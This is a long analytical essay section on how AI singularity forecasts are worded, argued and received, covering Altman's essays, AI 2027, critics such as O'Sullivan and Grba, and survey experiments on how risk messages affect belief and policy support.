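| Response | Cost if the danger is real | Cost if it isn't | 1% | 5% | 15% | 30% |
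| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| Build resilience | 60 | 1 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 9.9 | 18.7 |
| Build resilience and restrict AI | 40 | 6 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Doing nothing costs least when the probability is below about 2.4%, building resilience alone costs least from there to 20%, and adding restrictions costs least above 20%. If one adviser says 5% and another says 15%, the government can build resilience without settling the disagreement. If they say 15% and 30%, their estimates favor different policies, and more evidence would be worth paying for. Judging whether a probability is above 20% is usually easier than estimating it exactly.

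The other numbers can matter more than the probability. If resilience pays for itself by preventing ordinary cyberattacks, it costs nothing when the danger isn't real, and it beats doing nothing at any probability above zero. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would make a disaster worse. If that raised the 40 in the last row to 65, restrictions would cost 5 more than resilience alone at every probability. In that case, the government should study what restrictions do before it commissions another forecast.

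The size of the disaster matters most. If every figure in the "danger is real" column were a hundred times larger, restrictions would have the lowest expected loss whenever the probability of danger exceeded about 0.25%. That threshold is below even the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely God is. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live can make the loss from extinction as large as they like. The choice then depends mainly on how to value those lives, which no forecast can settle.

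## How singularity claims are worded and argued

Most people hear about the singularity from executives' essays, newspaper headlines or warnings about the end of the world that give no probability. The wording of such a claim is evidence for it only if the speaker would be less likely to use those words if the claim were false. Few common rhetorical devices meet this condition, though some make a claim easier to check.

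### Terms from physics and biology

In June 2025, Altman published a short essay called *The Gentle Singularity* on his blog. It opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." A year later, he said that people were "in the singularity".

Physicists can calculate where a black hole's event horizon lies from its mass and spin. Altman gives no comparable way to locate the event horizon he says humanity has crossed, so readers have to guess what he means. He might mean that people can no longer stop the development of AI. Fortune (2025) took him to mean that AI had begun to improve itself. Someone who knows Vinge's essay might think he meant that nobody can predict what comes next. A reader could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

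The event horizon comparison would also explain why little has visibly changed. According to general relativity, an astronaut falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special at the horizon. Altman likewise finds the world "much less weird than it seems like it should be". A normal-looking world is compatible with his claim, but people would also see one if he were wrong.

Later he describes the use of AI in AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He admits this isn't the same as an AI rewriting its own code without people. But a larva normally grows into an adult, so "larval" implies that full self-improvement will follow, which is the point in dispute. He could have described the same facts without making a prediction by writing that AI helps researchers improve AI.

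Altman also writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is true at every point on every exponential curve, which is also why Kurzweil's curve has no real "knee". The remark supports Altman's view that rapid change may feel gradual to the people living through it, but not his claim that a takeoff has started.

Much of the essay is reassuring. Altman writes that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz objects in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman is trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine, when "very clearly" the default is that it won't be. Neither Altman's examples nor the phrase "very clearly" is evidence of how things will turn out.

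### Dates and inside knowledge

In his essay, Altman also wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can work out new insights, and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. The first forecast was good, given this year's mathematical proofs. The second can hardly be wrong, because "may" also allows for the robots not arriving.

An exact date makes a claim easier to check, but it isn't a reason to believe the claim. It can suggest a careful calculation, and sometimes there was one, as with the 1960 paper that named Friday, 13 November 2026. But a carefully calculated forecast can still be wrong.

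Altman appeals to inside knowledge when he writes that "most of the path in front of us is now lit". He may well have seen results at OpenAI that outsiders hadn't, and these can be strong evidence. But he gives readers only his conclusion, and to judge it they need to know what he saw, or at least how often his earlier claims of this kind came true. Todd uses such a record to make a rough correction: when company heads predict something within six months, he expects it to take six to eighteen.

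Inside knowledge is even harder to use when the insiders are anonymous. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion that Yudkowsky (2025) opened, one commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 whose hosts were close to Open Philanthropy. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, so the commenter couldn't name them. Readers can't tell what the hosts knew or whether they had good reasons.

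### "It is coming whatever we do"

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan criticises claims of inevitability. O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, writes that when technology leaders say nobody can stop progress, "what they mean is, you can't stop us".

The statement that AGI is coming whatever people do combines a technical claim, that engineers can build it, with a political claim, that nobody will stop them. Trends in AI ability are evidence about the technical claim. The political claim depends on how many companies and countries could build AGI, whether they could detect one another's work, and what each would lose by waiting. Someone who gives the technical claim an 80% chance, and the political claim a 70% chance if the technical one is true, should give AGI a 56% chance, which is high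 but far from inevitable.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* quotes a 1932 speech in which the British politician Stanley Baldwin used similar language about aircraft. He thought it impossible to abolish flying, because "we have never known mankind go back on a new invention". He added that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Flying was not abolished, but European civilisation survived the war. Even when a technology is sure to exist, people can affect how fast it spreads and what it does. Ten years before Baldwin's speech, the main naval powers had signed a treaty limiting warship construction, although they could not uninvent warships either.

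O'Sullivan is right that funding and political choices affect which technologies people build, but he doesn't estimate how much difference another choice would make. If one country stopped funding AGI research and four others continued, AGI might arrive only a little later. A conditional forecast, such as "a 60% chance by 2035 if no government intervenes", is more informative than either "inevitable" or "a political choice", and it leaves open whether governments should intervene.

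### Prophets and the end of the world

Several scholars have compared predictions about AI with religious prophecy. In the book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci examined popular science books about robots and AI, including works by Kurzweil, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, summarise what he found. The books share four ideas with Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world:

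- The world is divided between two opposed sides.
- People feel alienated in it.
- A new and transcendent world will end the division.
- Its inhabitants will have purified bodies.

Kurzweil's prediction that people will merge with machines fits the last idea well.

*Prophetic memory* (Cambridge University Press) covers more recent social media posts, books, interviews and press articles by or about people such as Altman, Musk, Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. It argues that these speakers draw, usually without realising it, on a template from the Hebrew Bible in which a prophet appears in a time of crisis, sees what is coming, warns of disaster and offers a way to survive. Harari's fear that AI could turn the universe into "a realm of utter darkness" resembles Jeremiah's vision of heavens without light.

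The parallels are real, and they may explain why some forecasts sound so weighty. The study can't show how common the parallels are, because Lagerkvist and colleagues searched for texts that combined AI with words such as "apocalypse" and chose those that displayed the rhetoric they wanted to examine. They say they weren't aiming for a comprehensive analysis.

Their template is also very flexible. They count Altman's phrase "we'll see in the coming years" as a sign of a prophet, though they concede it may sound commonplace. Harari denies being a prophet, and they count this as another parallel because the prophet Amos denied it too. They call it "a clear prophecy" when Altman says in 2016 that hardware able to replicate his brain should exist in about thirteen years. His statement is also an ordinary hardware forecast, which people can test in 2029 by comparing the available hardware with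 estimates of the brain's computing power.

A forecast can resemble prophecy and still be right. Palladium quotes a 1932 history of mining by T. A. Rickard, who used the biblical fall of Nineveh to warn that the forces civilisation had created could destroy it. Weapons did become far more destructive by 1945, but civilisation survived. Rickard's imagery did not help readers judge whether either would happen.

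The comparison with religion gives more reason for distrust when people keep a belief after the arguments for it have failed. Palladium describes how popular fears of nuclear war moved from worldwide radiation to "nuclear winter", in which soot blocks the sun, while the conclusion that civilisation would end stayed the same. Someone who finds a new argument for the same disaster each time an old one fails may have started from the conclusion. But people also change their arguments because they have learned something. Palladium accepts that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning. It also says that some dangers shrank because governments acted, as they did on industrial pollution in the 1970s.

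Lagerkvist and colleagues end with the Hebrew Bible's tests for a false prophet. A false prophet speaks for the wrong god, speaks for the right one without a commission, or makes predictions that fail. Only the last test concerns accuracy. People can apply it to AI forecasts by scoring them, but only after the predicted date has passed.

### Who gains from the claim

O'Sullivan's main argument is that predictions of superintelligence serve more as "a strategy for power" than as a warning. He thinks they distract governments from harm AI already does, for example through software that dictates warehouse workers' movements. He also thinks they make AI companies look like the only ones who can keep the world safe.

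He supports this with a history of the idea, executives' public statements, and government policies. His strongest example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's stated purpose was to benefit humanity, but employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and board members ended up resigning. The episode shows that the board couldn't control the company when its staff and main investor objected, but not that the people who talked about superintelligence were insincere or wrong.

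The rest of the case is weaker. O'Sullivan doesn't show that lawmakers would have done more for warehouse workers if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. He also credits von Neumann, by way of Ulam, with the idea of machines that improve their own design, but Ulam's obituary of von Neumann doesn't mention it. He says himself that his proposals, such as giving workers a say over the software that manages them, don't depend on whether AGI arrives, so a reader could agree with all of them and still expect AGI in 2028.

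O'Sullivan also accuses the companies of profiting from both promises and warnings. Lagerkvist and colleagues make a similar point about Altman. In 2022 he wrote that people could cure all diseases, and in 2023 he signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to that from nuclear war, while his company went on building AI. The accusation is plausible because a promise attracts investors, and a warning makes the product seem powerful and suggests that only a careful company should build it. But warnings can frighten customers and lead to regulation, and neither work measures the overall effect on investment.

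The accusation is also too easy to confirm. If a company gains from making promises, from warning of dangers, and presumably from keeping quiet about them, then nothing it says could count against the accusation. Its actions might, for example if it gave up revenue by delaying a profitable model because of a danger it had found. The profit motive also doesn't explain warnings from people with no AI to sell. Kokotajlo, for example, had already left OpenAI when he published *AI 2027*. Such people can still have other interests, such as attention or donations.

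A claim can be true even when the speaker has a motive for making it. A drug company profits when people believe its drug works, but the drug may still work, and a good trial can settle the question regardless of what the company wants. Motive matters more when the speaker's word is the only evidence.

Suppose a reader gives superintelligence by 2030 a 10% chance. If it were near, an executive would say so 95% of the time, and if it were not, the executive would still say so 80% of the time. By Bayes's rule, the executive's announcement raises the reader's estimate to just under 12%. An expert with nothing to gain would say it was near 60% of the time if it were and 10% of the time if it were not, so the expert's statement raises the estimate to 40%. By the same reasoning, a dismissal from a critic who would have dismissed AI whatever it did deserves little weight, and an executive's admission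 that a milestone is further away than investors hope deserves more.

A forecaster's credentials can also reveal a conflict of interest. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander lists the team's credentials, including that one member's investment firm bought an early stake in Anthropic. The investment is some evidence of good judgement about AI, but it also gives the firm a financial interest in AI's success.

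A speaker's record is often a better guide than guesses about motive. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* grants that Yudkowsky has probably thought about the subject more than anyone else and developed many of the first arguments about AI risk. It also gives evidence that he made dramatic, apparently overconfident predictions at each stage of his career. The post concludes that this record at least offsets his experience, so his estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers. That is a reason not to defer to his probability estimates, but his published arguments still need an answer.

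### A forecast told as a story

*AI 2027* is the best-known singularity claim told as a story. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its research. China steals its AI, an employee leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company races on and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

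Stories like this are open to the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran in 1982. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group how likely it was that there would be both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both events. Both events can't be more likely than the break alone, because every future with both also includes a break in relations. The invasion gave people a cause they could picture, which made the break seem more likely.

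*Burdensome Details* advises asking where each detail came from, such as how a futurist knows that the rival in an arms race will be China. If *AI 2027* depended on five events, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five happening would be only 17%. The story also gives its AI specific goals, which Eli Lifland, a co-author, thinks the team rated at perhaps 10% or 20% likely. Including those goals would lower the chance to about 2% or 3%.

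Critics can easily make the opposite mistake of rejecting the conclusion because one exact story is unlikely. If a hundred different stories ended with AI taking over, and each had a 0.2% chance, the chance of a takeover would be 20%. To reject the conclusion, a critic has to find an obstacle that would block most of the stories, not just an unlikely detail in one of them.

Kokotajlo and colleagues knew that the details of their scenario were unlikely, but they write that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague" and that a concrete account lets people state their disagreements and check later who was right. They also found that describing the whole picture made them notice questions they had missed. In *50* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland added that a scenario reaches more people because it "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. That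 is a good reason to write one, but the feeling is not evidence, and Alexander's rewrite to make the text more engaging did not make its events more likely.

Writing a scenario can teach its authors something. Lifland said he and his co-authors tried for a while to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than a few months. Nothing they wrote seemed realistic, because they found it so hard to imagine governments and companies agreeing to wait that long. This is weak evidence that such an agreement would be difficult, since other writers might have thought of a way to reach one.

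Always choosing the most likely next step would also have produced a misleading story. Lifland gives the example of a very strange event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who chose the most likely outcome month by month would never include one, but the chance of at least one over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few strange events, though critics could have singled out each added event as improbable.

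They wrote two endings partly because they feared that a single one would make them seem more confident than they were.

### A year in the title

Lifland told Filan that the title "AI 2027" led people to focus on the date more than the team had expected. Some readers took 2027 as the authors' median forecast and were annoyed to learn that it wasn't.

The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024. By publication, his median had moved to 2028. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about an 80% chance that progress will be slower. According to Lifland, the team finished the published timeline model late in the process, and it mainly explained the reasoning they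 had already used to choose the date.

The confusion grew when the forecasts changed. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained that the *Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that its authors were once confident in a 2027 date. Several newspapers had also compared the most likely year in the old forecast with median dates in the new ones. The table shows Kokotajlo's forecasts for AGI.

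| | April 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely year | 2027 | About 2028 or 2029 |
| Median | 2028 | December 2030 |

The median moved by two to three years and the most likely year by one or two, but comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with the new median, December 2030, suggests a delay of almost four years. Some articles also attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo, because the project's website showed Lifland's settings by default. The AI Futures Project admits that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

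In the discussion he opened, Yudkowsky said the authors had given up credibility for short-term gains by "pretending to be a prophet". Kokotajlo replied that they would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had complained before publication. Kokotajlo himself had argued for a while for "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Another participant doubted that the title mattered much, reasoning that nobody will mind it if AI has clearly transformed things by the end of 2027, and that "AI 2029" would have been no better if it hasn't. A title without a year would have kept many readers from misunderstanding what the authors were forecasting, even if it may have made little difference to the authors' reputation.

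### "Cult", "hype" and "the rapture of the geeks"

Sceptics' labels should be tested in the same way. "Hype" means that claims go beyond the evidence, so anyone who uses the word should say which claims do so and by how much. The word was fair for the promise that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, but it was a poor description of most of the recent forecasts of test scores, which were too low.

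Calling a group a cult could be relevant, because if its members copy their beliefs from one another and punish doubt, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view separately. But the critic has to show that this happens. In one discussion, Yudkowsky asked the community to refute him and its members did argue back, which is a small piece of evidence against the charge, though one thread can't settle how a whole community behaves. One member wrote that it wasn't obvious that Cotra's dates, which Yudkowsky had attacked, had aged worse than his own.

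The artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025) collects many of the harsher labels in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey of writing about AI's future. Grba writes of "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality" and repeats the joke that the singularity is "the rapture of the geeks". Some people do hope that AI will let them live forever. That hope may be a reason to give less weight to the dates they predict, but it doesn't affect what engineers can build.

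Grba also makes arguments that a reader can check. The first is that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* takes the possibility of such a machine for granted without explaining how it would first arise. This seems overstated, since O'Sullivan, who is no admirer, describes the book as sorting different routes to superintelligence. Grba also argues that software built to pursue a fixed goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. But the usual argument is that an AI might seek power and resources as a means, because they are useful for almost any goal. Critics can dispute that argument by testing whether AI systems seek power when it would help them, but calling it a fantasy is not a substitute for those tests.

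## What the wording does to belief and trust

A phrase such as "event horizon" can persuade people even when it provides no evidence. The recent experiments described here test how people respond to predictions about advanced AI, comparing different subjects, arguments and dates. None compares a metaphor with a plain statement of the same claim, so they can't show how the word "singularity" changes people's response to a headline.

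A message can affect whether people believe a claim, whether they trust the speaker, how concerned they feel and what action they support. These outcomes don't always go together. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, nearly three quarters of American adults wanted its development to be slow and heavily regulated. Few thought that AI at the level of human experts would quickly lead to superhuman AI, so many must have supported regulation without expecting an intelligence explosion.

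### Extinction and present harms

O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence distracts from the harm AI already does. If so, people who have just read about extinction might care less about bias or misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI catastrophes, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

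The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on views of immediate harms was inconsistent. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This is the direction the distraction argument predicts, but the result just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance, and the reported figures imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophes, whatever they had read.

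The main weakness is that people read a few headlines, answered straight away and could worry about as many things as they liked, whereas newspapers and parliaments have limited space and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the result for individuals but notes that it does not show what happens to public agendas, funding and regulation. O'Sullivan was mainly concerned with governments, so the result does not refute his claim, though the claim still lacks good evidence.

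### Messages that might make people act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Extinction came last overall and was worst or second-worst in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes.

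This method only compares messages with one another, so it can't show whether any of them would get people to act. Each theme's score also depends on just three messages. A line about an AI therapist did so badly that it lowered the score for the whole mental health theme, and clumsy writing could have hurt the extinction theme in the same way. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a reason for political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

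Real signatures would be better evidence than survey choices. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) included Change.org petition signatures in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They found widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government action, although AI has not yet become a strongly polarizing issue.

### Arguments and an expert's number

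AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* asked about 570 Americans to estimate the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments and answered again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

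One of the eleven arguments was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Readers rated it the third most compelling, but only two arguments did less to raise estimates. So people who call an argument compelling may not have changed their minds.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. It cited experts as giving extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", and a reader of the post suggested that people had lowered their estimates towards that number. Before reading any argument, the median participant had said 11% and the average was 24%, so a typical participant who respected the experts should have lowered their estimate. The fall may be a sign of trust in experts, and a forecaster who believes 5% is about right should be pleased by it, even though a campaigner would count it as a failure.

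This is weak evidence because only about 45 people read each argument, and AI Impacts itself calls the poll "small and scrappy". People also gave much lower probabilities when they entered their answers by choosing from buttons showing ranges.

Counterarguments had a larger effect. In the first round, AI Impacts listed some under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. A writer could also mention objections and answer them.

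### An evening at Harvard

That is roughly what happened at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares (2026) report the audience's views before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

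Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who knew less about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
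| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two experts changed their answers, so the last row shows little. Confidence also rose, most among people who had known only a little. That isn't obviously good, since an hour with one speaker isn't much reason to feel surer about a question that divides specialists. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

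The study had no control group, and its participants had chosen to attend a talk about extinction. They answered the second survey right after the talk, when some may have felt pressure to agree. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the results exaggerate the effect. One of the two authors was also the speaker, so an independent team should repeat the study. The results are good evidence that a talk can change interested newcomers' views for an hour, but nobody knows whether the change lasted a month.

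Wilson reports in *Effective AI Outreach* that short explanations raised concern and support for regulation among 100 people. Wilson argues for more outreach of this kind and calls the study a pilot.

### Experts who read the arguments

Field (2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*) surveyed 111 AI experts and gave each of them one of four texts. Three were warnings: an excerpt from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that was mostly about other technologies, and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth, a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI, was the control because it mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

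The experts rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading the texts. On average they became slightly more concerned, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. They generally liked the texts, Russell's most of all. As in the AI Impacts poll, people could approve of an argument without changing their views much.

Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. About 90% of the experts Field invited didn't take part. The study therefore shows only that one short text didn't produce a large change, not that arguments can't change experts' minds.

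Experts who knew less about AI safety were also less concerned about catastrophe. People who are already worried have more reason to study the subject, so this correlation doesn't show that teaching experts more would raise their concern.

The experts' first answers also show that people can support action on a risk while believing it is overstated. Field found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

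### Telling people a date

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the test most relevant to forecasters. They told people that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace many workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises the results for 2,440 American adults. Taken together, the three messages raised concern about technological unemployment but not support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Nearer dates generally did not raise concern or support more than later ones.

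Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the 2060 date more credible, but they didn't test this. An effect that is significant in only one group also doesn't show that the groups differ. It is safer to conclude that setting the date 34 years earlier didn't clearly make people more worried.

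A date is also unlikely to change people's minds if they already expect something similar. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) found that the median public forecast in 2023 was two years until AGI. A prediction of 2026 would not have surprised people who believed that. They may not have held the belief firmly, though, and the two years have already passed. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that many people in Sweden expected human-level AI to take more than 20 years, so the same prediction might have surprised them more.

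Information about their own jobs may influence people more than a forecast date. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers how likely people in particular occupations were to lose their jobs to automation. This changed the workers' preferred levels of taxation and government handouts.

General information about automation has had mixed effects. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) describes three earlier experiments by Zhang in which raising awareness of automation didn't increase support for policies to prepare workers. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings about automation and jobs, which made them less worried. The findings also shifted their policy preferences, in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs.

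Support for policy can also rise when fear doesn't. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults. Those who tried generative AI felt no more at risk and liked the technology better, but they became more supportive of progressive social policy. Measuring only fear would have missed this political effect.

### Trust in the speaker

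Trust is the least studied of the four outcomes. None of these experiments gave people the same forecast from different speakers, which would be the simplest way to measure how much the speaker matters.

LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that 15% of Americans in an Anthropic poll trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, while 43% trusted independent experts. But trusting someone to make decisions is different from believing their forecasts. People might reject a company's plan for regulating AI and still believe its engineers about what a new model can do.

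Attention is an even poorer measure of trust. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million in 48 hours.

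Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had turned against data centres by September. He also describes an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so 100 million views are no evidence that Coxon was right. Several Anthropic safety researchers publicly supported Coxon, which is better evidence because they knew the company from the inside.

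### Did the warnings fail?

A warning is a failed prediction only if the event it predicted didn't happen by the date it gave. The best-known AI warnings haven't failed in this way, though some critics say that researchers have cried wolf because companies keep releasing new systems and the world hasn't ended. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it gave no date. That year Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be called wrong before 2043. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 in 2019 because it was worried about misinformation and other misuse, not the end of the world.

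The critics have a point about some warnings. In 2023 one think tank proposed strict controls on models trained with as few as 10²³ operations, although companies had already released models above that level. People can reasonably count a badly chosen limit against the judgement of whoever chose it, even though a proposal isn't a prediction. Critics can also fairly point to Yudkowsky's early forecasts, described in the previous section. Vague warnings have a drawback too, since someone who never gives a date can't be proved wrong but can't earn a good record either.

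A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against most warnings. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. If the chance is exactly 10% and spread evenly over the ten years, there is a 97% chance that the first three pass safely. If someone says 90%, that chance is still 73%. Neither forecaster would have to change their mind much after three safe years, but the one who said 90% should be much less confident after nine.

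A quiet outcome may also mean that a warning worked. Before 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded the problem had never been serious.

Polls show no general loss of concern about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If repeated warnings had worn people out, both figures should have fallen. But other causes of concern, such as the dispute over data centres or news of what AI can now do, could be hiding a crying-wolf effect. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* also found that concern about AI in daily life had grown by June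 2026, before Coxon's post.

People can be concerned about AI without supporting a ban. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

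Research on expired climate predictions offers indirect evidence about what happens when dated warnings fail. In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970, 48 of which had passed their dates by the end of 2020. Rode and Fischbeck worried that such failures undermine trust in climate science, especially when the forecaster hadn't mentioned any uncertainty. But they didn't measure trust, and climate science has a much longer record of successful forecasts than AI safety does. Their work makes it plausible that a failed date would reduce trust in AI safety, but it doesn't show by how much.

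### Changing a date in public

Forecasters have to revise their dates as evidence comes in, but this report has only a few cases that show how audiences react. Hinton's announcement in 2023 that he now expected general AI much sooner became a reference point for years. After the AI Futures Project published later dates in December 2025, several newspapers exaggerated the change. The direction of a change may affect how audiences react, but so may Hinton's much greater fame and his recent departure from Google.

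Revising a forecast isn't in itself a sign of failure. A forecaster who learned a great deal in a year and still gave the same probabilities would be harder to trust. Repeated revisions in one direction, such as a doomsday date that is postponed by a year every year, are more worrying, because a forecaster who notices the pattern should already have moved further. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later in 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026. They didn't keep getting later, but the changes fit Mowshowitz's complaint that the group should have made a large part of its November revision sooner.

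### Presenting a forecast

Most of the experiments measured whether people changed their minds, not whether they ended up closer to the truth. Someone presenting a forecast should want listeners to come away with the forecaster's actual probabilities, even if some listeners become less worried. In the table, "untested" means none of the experiments above tested the advice on an audience.

| Advice | Evidence |
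| --- | --- |
| State the milestone and how people can judge whether it has happened | Reasonable but untested |
| Give probabilities for a range of dates | Reasonable but untested |
| Don't choose a nearer date to get people's attention | Tested once: nearer dates generally didn't raise concern or policy support |
| Answer the objections you mention | Partly tested: estimates fell when a small poll listed objections without replies |
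| Explain what the forecast means for the listener's own work | Tested for job losses, where it changed views on tax and handouts |
| State in advance what would change the forecast | Reasonable but untested |
| Keep every version on a dated public list | Reasonable but untested |

The untested advice is based on mistakes that people have already made. Some readers of *AI 2027* mistook the year in the title for a median. A range of dates beside it might have prevented this. Altman's claims about the singularity are almost impossible to score because he didn't name a milestone.

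A forecast that follows this advice can be short, as in this example with invented numbers: "On 5 December 2026, I give a 25% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI company will be able to replace all its programmers with AI. I give 50% by the end of 2032 and 80% by the end of 2045. The other 20% covers later dates and the possibility that it never happens. If METR finds a time horizon of a working month by July 2027, I will move these dates earlier. If the longest it has found by then is still under two weeks, I will move them later. In August I gave 40% by the end of 2032." The August and December probabilities for 2032 refer to the same milestone and date, so readers can see how much the forecast has changed.
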